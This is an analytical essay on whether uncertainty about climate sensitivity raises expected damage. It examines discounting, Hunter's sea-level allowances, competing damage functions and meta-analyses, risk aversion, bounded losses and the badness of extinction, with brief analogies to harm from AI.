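The spread may be slow to shrink further. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) used simulated future measurements of temperature and ocean heat to test how quickly scientists could learn the true sensitivity. It found that they might pin down a low value by the end of the century, but another 80 years of data would not be enough to pin down a high one. If sensitivity is high, the uncertainty premium may therefore last for most of the period in which people have to decide what to do.

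### Discounting and slow warming

Economists discount future damage, giving it less weight the later it comes. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that a million dollars of damage in 300 years counts as about $50,000 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but less than 50 cents at 5%. If uncertainty added damage only in the distant future, a high discount rate could make that added damage negligible.

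They replied that higher sensitivity makes the planet warm faster, so the larger damages also arrive sooner. No discount rate can make $100 million due now worth less than $80 million due later. They concluded that discounting was unlikely to overturn their result.

Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, stressed that a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully, which counts against the argument. A climate with high sensitivity sheds extra heat inefficiently, so it has to warm a long way before it is back in balance, while the deep ocean keeps absorbing heat. The warming time grows roughly with the square of the sensitivity. If a climate with a sensitivity of 1.5°C needs 50 years to complete 63% of its warming, one with a sensitivity of 15°C needs 5,000 years.

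The two claims are compatible because a high-sensitivity climate passes any given temperature sooner than a low-sensitivity one but takes longer to reach its own final temperature. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge the slow adjustment in a footnote.

Their reply is still insufficient, because it compares one warm world with one cooler world. A mean-preserving spread makes both kinds of world more likely, so its effect on expected damage depends on how damage at a given date varies with sensitivity. In Roe and Bauman's model, even a climate whose warming has no limit warms by only about 6°C in the 250 years after carbon dioxide suddenly doubles. Damage at that date must therefore level off as sensitivity rises, so it is not convex in sensitivity over the whole range, even if it is convex in temperature.

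A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose carbon dioxide doubles suddenly and the surplus heat diffuses into a bottomless ocean. With sensitivity *S*, the warming after *t* years is

*T*(*t*) = *S* × [1 − exp(*t*/*τ*) × erfc(√(*t*/*τ*))]

Here erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows, and *τ* is a timescale proportional to the square of *S*. The table uses Annan's damage function, with *τ* set so that a climate with a sensitivity of 1.5°C completes 63% of its warming in 50 years.

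| Time after doubling | Damage if sensitivity is 3°C for certain | Expected damage with even odds of 1°C or 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| 300 years | 1.19% | 1.18% |
| 500 years | 1.41% | 1.47% |
| Final state | 2.56% | 3.69% |

In this model, uncertainty about sensitivity lowers expected damage for about three centuries, even though damage is convex in temperature. At a discount rate of 1% or more, the reduction over those centuries outweighs any later increase, so uncertainty also lowers total discounted damage. The dates are only illustrative, because the model leaves out the ocean's fast-warming surface layer and has carbon dioxide double instantly. But the example is still a counterexample to the general claim that uncertainty raises expected discounted damage at any discount rate.

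The argument can be repaired by applying it to the warming at each date instead of to sensitivity. If damage is convex in temperature, a mean-preserving spread in the warming of 2100 cannot lower the expected damage in that year. Discounting multiplies that damage by a positive number, so it does not change the direction of the effect. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather framed the argument this way in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk* (2026), where he wrote that "climate uncertainty is not our friend", because the 2.9°C expected by 2100 under current policies could turn out to be 4°C.

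The repair reduces the effect of uncertainty, because warming over the next century is less uncertain than sensitivity. Scientists quantify the faster response as the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Forster and colleagues put this at 1.8°C, with a likely range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C. With Annan's damage function, that spread adds only about 0.05% of GDP to a loss of 0.92%.

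A steeper damage function would change this result much more than different assumptions about the ocean would. Roe and Bauman modelled high emissions through the century, which gave a median warming of 4°C by 2100 and a range of about 3°C to 8°C. With roughly quadratic damages, society should be willing to give up 0.3% of its consumption to avoid the damage. When they added a term that grows with warming to the power of 6.75, the figure rose to about 40%, with the physics and discounting unchanged.

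Economic growth can also reverse the result, because economists discount harm to richer people more heavily. In another version of their paper, Freeman and colleagues simulated a world in which growth and warming are uncertain and correlated. If society is very averse to risk and the correlation is above about 0.4, uncertainty about warming lowers willingness to pay, because the hottest futures tend to be the richest. They doubted that anyone could be confident even about whether the correlation is positive or negative. Growth that increases emissions would make it positive, while cheap clean energy could make it negative.

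### Whether expected damage is the right measure

In the 2014 simulation, the wider distribution raises expected damage by 65% but lowers median damage by 39%, from 8.8 to 5.3. It also lowers the chance of warming by more than 2°C, which many people treat as the limit of safety, from 99% to 57.5%. Somebody who cared only about staying under 2°C, or only about median damage, would prefer the wider distribution.

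Lewandowsky and colleagues called this reaction a bad gamble, because severe outcomes add more damage than mild ones avoid. This is the usual argument for using expected values, and it is strong when the size of the loss matters. A homeowner who looked only at the median outcome, for example, would never insure against fire. Expected value is harder to defend as a complete measure when the loss is very large and happens only once, since nobody experiences the average. But most people who object for this reason want to weight the worst outcomes more heavily than their probability alone would, which strengthens the argument from uncertainty.

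### Sea-level rise

Lewandowsky and colleagues also gave an example that they said does not assume convex economic damages. Suppose the sea is expected to rise by 0.5 metres by the end of the century, and a town wants to raise its dikes so that floods are no more frequent than today. Raising them by 0.5 metres is enough if the rise is certain, but the town needs about 1 metre if the rise has a standard deviation of about 0.36 metres.

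The method comes from one of their number, the oceanographer John Hunter. Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*, started from the statistics of storm tides, the high water levels that tides and storms produce together. The expected number of times the water exceeds a height *z* in a given period is roughly

*N* = exp((*μ* − *z*)/*λ*)

where *μ* is the height that the water exceeds once on average, and *λ* measures how variable the extremes are. If the average sea level rises by *x*, *N* is multiplied by exp(*x*/*λ*). Hunter fitted this formula to 198 tide-gauge records from around the world and found that *λ* is typically about 0.1 metres. A rise of 0.5 metres therefore makes floods roughly 150 times as frequent.

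This exponential function is convex, so the example does depend on convexity, although it seems not to. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 metres and the rise will be either 0.3 or 0.7 metres, with even odds. Floods become 20 times as frequent in the first case and 1,097 times as frequent in the second, for an average of 558 times. To keep the expected frequency of floods unchanged, the town must raise its dikes by 0.63 metres, although the expected rise is only 0.5 metres. If the rise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the dikes must be raised by the expected rise plus *σ*²/(2*λ*).

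Hunter attributes the extra height to the positive second derivative of flood frequency. If frequency rose in a straight line with sea level, the required height would equal the expected rise, however uncertain that rise was. Lewandowsky and colleagues are right that the example needs no assumption about money, but it does need a convex harm function, with the number of floods as the harm. This curve is better supported than most economic damage functions because tide gauges record how often the sea reaches each height.

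The figure of 1 metre is less reliable, because the standard deviation of 0.36 metres comes from a projection in which Hunter expected the sea to rise by 1 metre, not 0.5. His lower projection had an expected rise of 0.54 metres and a standard deviation of 0.17 metres, and the required height averaged 0.69 metres, or 26% more than the expected rise. For the higher projection, it averaged 1.44 metres. It would have been about 1.67 metres with a normal distribution, but Hunter used a distribution that ruled out a rise of more than 2 metres. Because the curve is so steep, even very unlikely rises add noticeably to the height of the dike.

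Planners now use the method. The UK's national climate projections include allowances of this kind for 2040 onward, according to the Met Office's *Hunter-style sea level rise allowances technical note*.

The result also depends on measuring harm by the expected number of floods. Hunter considered using the chance of at least one flood instead, but rejected it because, once that chance is high, it is a poor guide to how many floods to expect. The chance also cannot exceed 100%, so its curve flattens as the sea rises. Suppose a certain rise would bring an average of two floods over the life of a building, which makes the chance of at least one 86%. If the rise is instead equally likely to be 0.2 metres lower or higher, and *λ* is still 0.1 metres, the expected number of floods increases to 7.5, but the chance of at least one falls to 62%.

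## How strongly climate damages curve upward

Lewandowsky and colleagues relied on the claim that all economic models have convex damages. That is almost true, but convexity alone doesn't determine the size of the premium, which can range from zero for a straight line to enormous for a sixth power. Economists have published damage functions near both extremes.

### What the exponent is worth

Many damage functions make damage proportional to the warming *T* raised to some power *p*. In Annan's function, *p* is 2. For a power function, the rule that the premium is roughly half the curvature times the variance becomes

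premium ÷ damage at the mean ≈ ½*p*(*p* − 1) × variance ÷ mean²

The factor ½*p*(*p* − 1) is 0 when *p* = 1 (linear damages), 0.375 when *p* = 1.5, 1 when *p* = 2 and 15 when *p* = 6. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.5 therefore cuts the premium by more than three fifths. The table compares exact results for even odds of 1.5°C or 4.5°C with those for a certain 3°C.

| Exponent | Expected damage ÷ damage at 3°C | Premium, as a share of damage at 3°C |
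|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 75% |
| 6 | 5.70 | 470% |

In the 2014 simulation, expected damage rises by 65% with an exponent of 2 and by 21% with an exponent of 1.5. With a sixth power, expected damage becomes about 1,800 times as large, which is absurd because losses cannot exceed the total that could be lost.

### Nordhaus's square and Weitzman's steeper curve

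The best-known quadratic damage function is in Nordhaus's DICE model. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), which presents the latest version of the model, puts damage at 3.1% of output for 3°C of warming and 7.0% for 4.5°C. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 percentage points come from a survey of published studies, 1 point from a study of tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly, and 0.5 points from the modellers' own allowance for effects that the studies leave out.

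Barrage and Nordhaus assumed that each part of the damage grows with the square of the warming. Some evidence supports the level of damage at 3°C, but the 25% premium follows from the choice of a square, for which they cite two earlier reviews. They warn that they fitted the function only to estimates for warming of up to 4°C, that evidence beyond that is very limited, and that a quadratic may miss damage that sets in at a threshold.

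The economist Martin Weitzman thought the quadratic far too mild for extreme warming. The DICE function of his day implied a loss of only 8% of consumption at 6°C and 26% at 12°C. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, kept its quadratic term and added a much steeper one, so that the share of consumption left after warming of *T* degrees is

*C*(*T*) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)⁶·⁷⁵⁴]

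He chose the last term so that the world loses half its consumption at 6°C of warming and 99% at 12°C. He supported the second figure with a study of heat exposure, which estimated that after 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places that get hot enough at least once a year to kill a person in about six hours. But he presented both figures as guesses and wrote that all damage functions are "made up", especially for extreme situations.

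The exponent of 6.754 comes from those two guesses, not from measurement. To match them, the last term must equal 0.914 at 6°C and 98.7 at 12°C. Doubling the temperature must therefore multiply that term by 108, which is 2 to the power of 6.754. If Weitzman had guessed a 95% loss at 12°C instead of 99%, the exponent would have been 4.35.

At 3°C, Weitzman's curve and the quadratic are close, with losses of 2.9% and 2.1%. But if warming is equally likely to be 1.5°C or 4.5°C, expected damage on Weitzman's curve is 7.9%, which is 2.7 times the damage when warming is certain to be 3°C. The curve steepens until about 6°C and then flattens, because losses can't exceed 100%.

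The choice between the curves matters even more at high concentrations of greenhouse gases. Weitzman considered a concentration equivalent to 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which some models at the time treated as an acceptable target. With the same lognormal distribution of climate sensitivity, the chance of losing more than half of consumption was about 0.1% with the quadratic curve and 19% with his own. There are no data on the economy at such temperatures that could show which curve is more accurate.

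### Damage to economic growth

DICE and Weitzman's function both describe a level effect, meaning that warming lowers output by some percentage. Other economists estimate a growth effect, where warming slows economic growth and the loss accumulates year after year. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol 2024) reviews studies that relate growth to temperature. In two of them, the preferred model is a straight line, so each extra degree takes the same amount off the growth rate. Most of the others fit a parabola. An earlier draft (Tol 2022) combined seven growth studies and found almost exactly a straight line, with each degree lowering annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

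When each degree of warming lowers economic growth by the same amount, the lost share of income is very large but concave in warming, so uncertainty slightly lowers the expected loss. Suppose warming stays constant for 80 years and each degree costs 0.2 points of growth a year. Income ends up about 21% lower with 1.5°C of warming, 38% lower with 3°C and 51% lower with 4.5°C. Even odds of 1.5°C or 4.5°C therefore give an expected loss of 36%, which is less than the loss from a certain 3°C. This happens because growth losses compound, so each further degree reduces income by about the same proportion, and earlier degrees have already made that income smaller.

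Tol's global version of the 2015 parabola by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel implies that 3°C of warming, if certain, would have almost no effect on growth. But an even chance of 1.5°C or 4.5°C would lower expected growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, because the loss at 4.5°C exceeds the gain at 1.5°C.

Tol doubts that a permanently warmer climate lowers economic growth forever. In standard growth theory, a shock to output affects growth only temporarily, and studies comparing permanent and temporary effects have mostly found more support for temporary ones. Only nine of 800 statistical models passed one test, and growth depended on the level of temperature in only two of those nine. If Tol is right, the largest damage estimates are among the least reliable.

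### Howard and Sterner's meta-analysis

Howard and Sterner (2025) searched the literature for estimates of global climate damage and combined them in a meta-analysis, *Methodology Matters*. They presented an updated version in January 2026. They used 105 estimates from 38 studies, up from 26 estimates from 20 studies in their previous analysis.

They let the data choose the exponent. They tried powers in steps of 0.1, along with a line that bends at 3.3°C, a quadratic, and a curve with both a second and a sixth power. To compare these forms they used statistical criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. An exponent of 1.5 did best, which gave three components of damage, in percent of GDP:

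- 0.622 × *T*¹·⁵ for ordinary damage;
- 1.775 × *T*¹·⁵ for catastrophic damage, such as that from tipping points;
- 1.997 × *T* for effects on growth.

Ordinary damage at 3°C is 3.2% of GDP, close to the DICE figure. Adding the growth effect raises it to 9.2%. With or without that effect, even odds of 1.5°C or 4.5°C add 0.31% of GDP to expected damage compared with a certain 3°C, because the growth effect rises linearly with temperature.

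Economists disagree about whether to include catastrophes and growth effects, so Howard and Sterner weighted each by an estimate of the probability that it belongs in the calculation. The weights are 62.1% for tipping points and 60.2% for growth effects. The combined function is

damage = 1.202 × *T* + 1.724 × *T*¹·⁵

It gives a loss of 12.6% of GDP if warming is certain to be 3°C, and an expected loss of 13.4% under the even odds. Damage at 3°C is four times as large as in DICE, but the curvature is weaker, so the premium is only slightly larger, at 0.85% of GDP compared with 0.78%.

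Even this premium is poorly supported. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the catastrophic term, whose coefficient of 1.775 has a standard error of 1.858 and so is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Howard and Sterner's alternative version, which uses a narrower estimate of tipping-point damage, gives a loss of 7.1% if warming is certain to be 3°C, and a premium of 0.34%.

### Tol's eight curves

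Tol worked with fewer estimates, 69 from 39 studies, and kept growth studies separate because he considers it wrong to mix the two kinds of effect. He fitted several published functional forms to the estimates and weighted each by how well it fits. The table lists the results and the premium each form implies for even odds of 1.5°C or 4.5°C.

| Form | Fitted damage, % of income | Weight | Premium, as a share of damage at 3°C |
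|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 0.45*T* + 0.082*T*² | 20.8% | 9% |
| Hyperbolic sine | sinh(0.41*T*) | 18.4% | 20% |
| Quadratic | 0.17*T*² | 17.4% | 25% |
| Straight line | 0.79*T* | 13.9% | 0% |
| Line with a kink at 12.8°C | 0.79*T* below the kink | 13.2% | 0% |
| Square and sixth power | 0.19*T*² − 0.000011*T*⁶ | 11.8% | 23% |
| Square and seventh power | 0.18*T*² − 0.00000098*T*⁷ | 11.6% | 24% |
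| Exponential | 0.0078(*e*ᵀ − 1) | 0.1% | 142% |

These weights add up to 107%, so at least one must be a misprint. The weights in the 2022 draft, which used 61 estimates from 33 studies, are similar and add up to 100%. In both versions, no form stands out and the two straight lines together get more than a fifth of the weight, so the estimates can't rule out a premium of zero.

Tol's results do not support a curve as steep as Weitzman's. Tol named the forms with sixth and seventh powers after Weitzman, but in the fitted equations those terms are tiny and slightly reduce the damage. The exponential is the only form in the table that steepens sharply within the usual range of warming, and it gets almost no weight.

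The weighted average of Tol's curves puts the loss at 1.4% of income for 2.5°C of warming and 4.2% for 5°C, so doubling the warming triples the damage. Linear damage would double, and quadratic damage would quadruple. The implied exponent is about 1.6, so the curve bends more than Tol suggests when he calls it roughly linear. That exponent is close to Howard and Sterner's 1.5, although the two analyses disagree widely about the size of the damage.

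The next table compares the main functions under the same even odds. The weights in Tol's average are rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Damage function | Certain 3°C | Even odds of 1.5°C or 4.5°C | Premium, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tol, weighted average | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.24 |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.1% | 3.9% | 0.78 |
| Weitzman | 2.9% | 7.9% | 4.96 |
| Howard and Sterner, ordinary damage | 3.2% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
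| Howard and Sterner, combined | 12.6% | 13.4% | 0.85 |

Part of the apparent curvature could come from differences between studies, if those that looked at high warming also used more pessimistic methods. Studies that estimate damage at several temperatures avoid this problem, and Tol's list includes a few. In an economic model by Takakura and colleagues, going from 2°C to 4°C multiplies the loss by 4.3, slightly more than the factor of 4 that a quadratic function would give. In one by Kompas and colleagues, it multiplies the loss by 2.5. But in a survey of experts that Nordhaus published in 1994, the average estimated loss was 3.6% at 3°C and 6.7% at 6°C, which is less than double and implies a slightly concave damage function.

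The shape of the curve also depends on how damages are estimated. In the 2022 draft, Tol fitted the curves separately to each kind of study. The straight line got a weight of only 0.2% for models that simulate prices and trade across the whole economy, but it fitted best for expert surveys, with a weight of 27%.

### The retraction of Kotz and colleagues

One influential growth study has since been retracted. Kotz and colleagues published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* in April 2024, and central banks used its results in their climate scenarios. Other researchers found problems, and the team issued a revised analysis in August 2025. The revision found a smaller economic impact than the original, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025).

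*Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction. The Potsdam Institute announced the retraction in December 2025 (*Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*) and said the team would submit a new version for peer review. The institute maintained that the revised damages up to mid-century were still substantial and still exceeded the cost of cutting emissions.

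Howard and Sterner had included the study, so they repeated their analysis with a replacement by Bearpark and colleagues, who had written one of the critiques. The growth coefficient fell from 1.997 to 1.045 and was no longer statistically significant, while the coefficient on ordinary damage barely changed, from 0.622 to 0.614. Damage at 3°C, including growth effects, falls by almost a third, from 9.2% to 6.3% of GDP, but the premium stays at about 0.3%. The retraction weakens the case that climate damages are very large but has little effect on the estimate of how sharply they curve upward.

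*Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) responds to the retraction by recommending that banks and governments use a pool of estimates instead of a single study. It also notes that common methods leave out important harms, such as deaths from heat or wildfire smoke. Tol found that filling in the sectors each study had omitted raised its total by 72% on average. If the missing harms grow in proportion to the ones already counted, they raise the damage and the premium by the same percentage. Only harms that accelerate faster than the rest would make the curve bend more sharply.

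### How much of the premium is extrapolation

With even odds of 1.5°C or 4.5°C, the premium depends only on how damages curve between those two temperatures. The world had warmed by about 1.1°C by 2020, so nobody has observed the global economy in that range. Economists have inferred the damages there from comparisons between hot and cold places, the effects of unusually warm years, simulations and expert opinion. Tol notes that some statistical estimates come from samples with far less than 1°C of warming.

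This indirect evidence is reasonably good up to about 4°C. Most of the methods find that damage accelerates, and the two meta-analyses arrive at similar exponents from overlapping sets of studies. There is much less evidence above 4°C. Howard and Sterner's earlier meta-analysis, *Few and not so far between*, called the estimates above that temperature speculative and found that some of its results depended greatly on how those estimates were treated.

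The wider the distribution, the more the premium relies on this speculative range. With squared damages and the lognormal distribution fitted to the IPCC's 2021 range for climate sensitivity, about 83% of the premium comes from curvature between 1.5°C and 4°C, and 17% from curvature above 4°C. For the widest distribution in the 2014 simulation, the share from above 4°C is 55%. A steeper curve would raise the share from above 4°C in both cases.

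The evidence supports only a small increase in expected damage from uncertainty about warming. With the IPCC's 2021 range, uncertainty adds about 6% if damages are quadratic and about 2% if the exponent is 1.5. Uncertainty doubles or triples expected damage only if the range of warming is much wider or the damage curve is like Weitzman's. In either case, most of the increase comes from temperatures at which economists have had to guess the damage.

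## Upper limits on loss, risk aversion and the weight given to extinction

Weitzman's damage curve flattens above about 6°C because the world cannot lose more than everything it has. More generally, if harm rises with an uncertain quantity that has no upper limit, but harm itself has one, the harm function must stop being convex at some point.

### Where a limited loss stops being convex

A convex curve never becomes less steep. Suppose harm has reached 10% of everything there is to lose, and one more unit of the uncertain quantity would add 5 percentage points. If the curve were convex, every later unit would add at least 5 points, so harm would reach 100% within 18 units and then exceed it. That is impossible, so the curve must become less steep at some point, though we cannot tell from this argument where.

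Freeman and colleagues used a damage function with such a limit:

*D*(*T*) = 1 − exp(−*βT*²), with *β* = 0.006585

Here *D* is the share of consumption lost at a warming of *T* degrees. It is 5.8% at 3°C and approaches 100% at extreme temperatures. Its curvature is

*D*″(*T*) = 2*β*(1 − 2*βT*²) exp(−*βT*²)

which is positive only while *T* is below √(1/(2*β*)), or about 8.7°C. The loss at that temperature is 39%.

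Uncertainty raises the expected loss below the bend and lowers it above. A certain 3°C of warming reduces consumption by 5.8%, while even odds of 1.5°C or 4.5°C reduce it by 7.0% on average. At a certain 12°C the loss is 61.3%, but with even odds of 9°C or 15°C it averages 59.3%.

The bend has little effect on the climate argument because such high temperatures are very unlikely. In the main distribution that Freeman and colleagues used, with a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the chance of more than 8.7°C is less than one in a thousand.

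Harm from AI also has an upper limit, but nobody knows at what level of capability the harm curve would start to flatten. If AI systems may soon be able to do most of the harm that is possible, much of the probability could lie above that level, where more uncertainty about capability would lower expected harm.

### Loss of money and loss of welfare

The function *D* measures lost consumption, but a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, which gives the welfare that people get from each level of consumption *c*. The usual choice is

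*U*(*c*) = *c*¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − *γ*)

or the logarithm of *c* if *γ* = 1. The number *γ* is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If consumption falls by 1%, the value of an extra dollar rises by about *γ*%. With *γ* = 0, only the expected amount of money matters.

Even if damages are linear, concave utility makes uncertainty harmful. Even odds of losing nothing or 60% of consumption give the same expected loss as a certain loss of 30%. But somebody with *γ* = 1 would find the gamble as bad as a certain loss of 37%, and somebody with *γ* = 2 would find it as bad as a certain loss of 43%.

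Freeman and colleagues worked out how far damages can bend downward before this effect fails. If warming is independent of economic growth, every mean-preserving spread in warming raises willingness to pay to avoid it if and only if, at every possible temperature,

*D*″(*T*) > −*γ* *D*′(*T*)² ÷ (1 − *D*(*T*))

The condition comes from differentiating *U*(1 − *D*(*T*)) twice and requiring the result to be negative. When *γ* = 0, damages must be strictly convex. When *γ* is positive, the right-hand side is negative wherever damages are rising, so the damage curve can bend downward to some extent and still meet the condition. Their claim that the IPCC's wider 2013 range could be bad news rests on this result.

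For their own damage function, the condition simplifies to 1 > 2*β*(1 − *γ*)*T*². It holds up to 8.7°C if *γ* is 0 and up to 12.3°C if *γ* is 0.5. If *γ* is 1 or more, it holds at every temperature, even though the loss of consumption cannot exceed 100%.

The table gives the certain loss of consumption that would be as bad as each gamble.

| | Average of 3°C | Average of 12°C |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 5.8% | 61.3% |
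| Even odds of | 1.5°C or 4.5°C | 9°C or 15°C |
| *γ* = 0 | 7.0% | 59.3% |
| *γ* = 1 | 7.1% | 63.5% |
| *γ* = 3 | 7.5% | 70.0% |
| *γ* = 5 | 7.8% | 73.1% |

At ordinary levels of warming, most of the premium comes from the damage function, and risk aversion adds less than one percentage point. At extreme levels, risk aversion reverses the effect of uncertainty. Someone who thinks damages flatten out can still conclude that uncertainty makes things worse if *γ* is large enough.

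### Whether welfare can fall without limit

The condition holds everywhere when *γ* is 1 or more, because utility then falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. The loss of welfare therefore has no limit, even though the loss of money does. If *γ* is below 1, utility has a lower limit, so the loss of welfare is also limited and must stop being convex somewhere.

Millner (2013) notes in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that when *γ* is at least 1, utility has no floor, so any chance of zero consumption, however small, makes expected welfare minus infinity. A policy that leaves a one in a trillion chance of zero consumption then scores no better than one that leaves an even chance. Weitzman's related dismal theorem (2009) implies that if the probability of disastrous outcomes shrinks slowly enough as they get worse, society should be willing to give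 up an unlimited amount of consumption today to add a little in the future.

Weitzman took the theorem as a warning that standard climate economics gives too little weight to catastrophes. Millner agreed that many objections to the theorem fail, but concluded that constant relative risk aversion is the wrong assumption for catastrophes. Economists had adopted this assumption because it is easy to work with, and the axioms of expected utility do not require it.

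Millner's suggested replacement has a relative risk aversion of *c* ÷ (*ν* + *c*/*η*), where *c* is consumption and *ν* and *η* are positive constants. Relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does, so welfare has a floor. With any such floor, extremely improbable outcomes no longer determine which policy is best.

The floor also means that the loss of welfare is again convex only up to some level of warming. With Freeman and colleagues' damage function and consumption without warming set at 1, that level is about 11.2°C for *ν* = 1 and *η* = 4, one of the versions that Millner plotted. A smaller *ν* would raise that level but could not remove the limit.

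Society's welfare can lack a floor even when each person's welfare has one. Millner constructed a population in which everyone's utility has a floor but people differ in risk aversion. The sum of their utilities could still fall without limit, even at a positive level of consumption, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people dominated it. The result assumes that risk aversion has no maximum, which Millner admits may be unreasonable. But it undermines the inference that society should pay little to avoid catastrophes because most individuals would.

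### When harm is greatest in the richest futures

Freeman and colleagues' condition assumes that growth and warming are independent. In the exception among their simulations, which used a *γ* of 5, uncertainty about warming lowered willingness to pay because the hottest futures tended to be the richest.

A simpler example shows how this happens. Suppose consumption will either double or quadruple, with even odds, before warming reduces it. If *γ* is 5, an extra dollar is worth only 1/32 as much to people who are twice as rich. A given percentage loss costs them twice as many dollars, so it counts for 1/16 as much. Now replace a certain 3°C of warming with even odds of 1.5°C or 4.5°C, using the same damage function:

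- If warming is independent of growth, uncertainty raises the expected loss of welfare by 43%.
- If the hotter future is also the richer one, uncertainty lowers it by 63%.
- If the hotter future is the poorer one, uncertainty raises it by about 150%.

With *γ* = 1, a given percentage loss counts equally at every income, so the correlation makes no difference.

Freeman and colleagues did not write about AI, but if their exception extends to it, the exception could well matter more there than for climate change. Clean energy can break the link between growth and warming, whereas a more capable AI system might both speed up growth and increase the possible harm. If the harm were mainly lost income, and the people who suffered it shared in the growth, the largest losses would fall on those who could most easily bear them, and uncertainty about capability might lower the expected loss of welfare.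 Misalignment might have no link to growth, or a negative one if misaligned systems are less useful.

The analogy fails for extinction, which leaves no rich survivors for whom the loss is easier to bear. Extinction reduces consumption to zero, however high it would otherwise have been. Under the utility function above, the loss of welfare is infinite at every income if *γ* is at least 1, and finite but larger for richer people if *γ* is below 1, because they lose more consumption. Growth therefore does not make extinction less bad, though it may still be a reason to accept some risk, a trade-off that the economist Charles Jones has modelled.

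### Harm as a function of the share killed

Martin and Pindyck (2020) say in *Welfare costs of catastrophes* that most economic work on catastrophes treats them as a loss of consumption and leaves out mass death. They convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, using estimates of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Another approach treats the share of humanity killed as the uncertain quantity. That share cannot exceed 100%, so harm can have an upper limit and still be convex over the whole range.

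The shape of the curve then depends on how a welfare function counts people. Millner objects that Weitzman and his critics implicitly used average wellbeing, as though consumption could fall to zero without changing the size of the population. On that measure, a catastrophe that killed half of humanity and left the survivors as well off as before would do no harm. Adding up everyone's wellbeing avoids this, but it implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, happy one. Millner prefers to add up only the amount by which each person's wellbeing exceeds a fixed critical level *α*:

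value = number of people × (average wellbeing − *α*)

If the survivors' wellbeing stays the same, killing half of the population removes half of this value, and killing everyone removes all of it. Harm is therefore proportional to the share killed, as it is when harm is measured by the number of deaths.

If harm rises in proportion to deaths, even odds of killing nobody or everybody are exactly as bad as killing half of humanity for certain. Either way, about four billion people die on average, and each person has a 50% chance of dying. Many people would think the gamble worse because it might end human history, but there is a case for preferring it because everyone shares the same fate, instead of half dying and half surviving. Rheinberger and Treich explain in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that concern for equity can conflict in this way with aversion to catastrophe, which they define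 as a preference for less spread in losses around the same mean. Their review of studies found more evidence against such aversion than for it.

### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against treating harm as proportional to deaths in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the last 1% of deaths could prevent almost all of human history. He thought that people who value the total sum of happiness would agree with him, as would those who care most about science, art and progress towards a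 just world.

Parfit's view makes harm convex, with a jump at the end. Let killing everyone alive today count as 1, and let *J* be the additional loss of the whole human future. Harm then rises in a straight line towards 1 and jumps to 1 + *J* when the share killed reaches exactly 100%. (A convex function can jump only at an end of its range.)

| Share of humanity killed | Expected harm |
|---|---|
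| 50% for certain | 0.5 |
| Even odds of 1% or 99% | 0.5 |
| Even odds of 0% or 100% | 0.5 + *J*/2 |

Rendall cites an estimate that killing everyone would be roughly a million times worse than killing 99%. If *J* is about a million, the uncertainty premium in the last row is about 500,000 times the harm of killing everyone now alive. The second row has no premium, although its outcomes are almost as far apart. With this harm function, a spread raises expected harm only if it raises the probability of extinction.

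The size of *J* depends partly on values. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes the position that extinction, other things being equal, makes the world neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist. On that view, *J* is zero and the line is straight again. Some of the public may sympathise. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports US and Chinese surveys in which 21% to 27% of participants said that extinction in the next 100 years would be neither good nor bad, though 66% to 70% said it would be bad.

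Parfit's prediction about most people was right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a British sample to make a similar comparison, using 80% killed instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes as expected, only 23% found the step from 80% to 100% killed greater than the step from nobody to 80%. The figure was 50% when the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences, and 77% when they described a very long and very good future for the survivors' descendants.

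The other 77% of the first group may still accept convexity. If harm were proportional to the square of the share killed, the first step would account for 64% of the harm and the second for 36%, so someone with that convex harm function would still call the first step greater.

Parfit's jump also depends on humanity recovering from anything short of extinction. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this with standard population models. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so if a disaster leaves those resources intact, each survivor has more of them and the population recovers. In the Barro-Becker model, where parents weigh the economic costs and benefits of having children, recovery is not guaranteed, and the long-run loss can be proportionally larger than the initial one.

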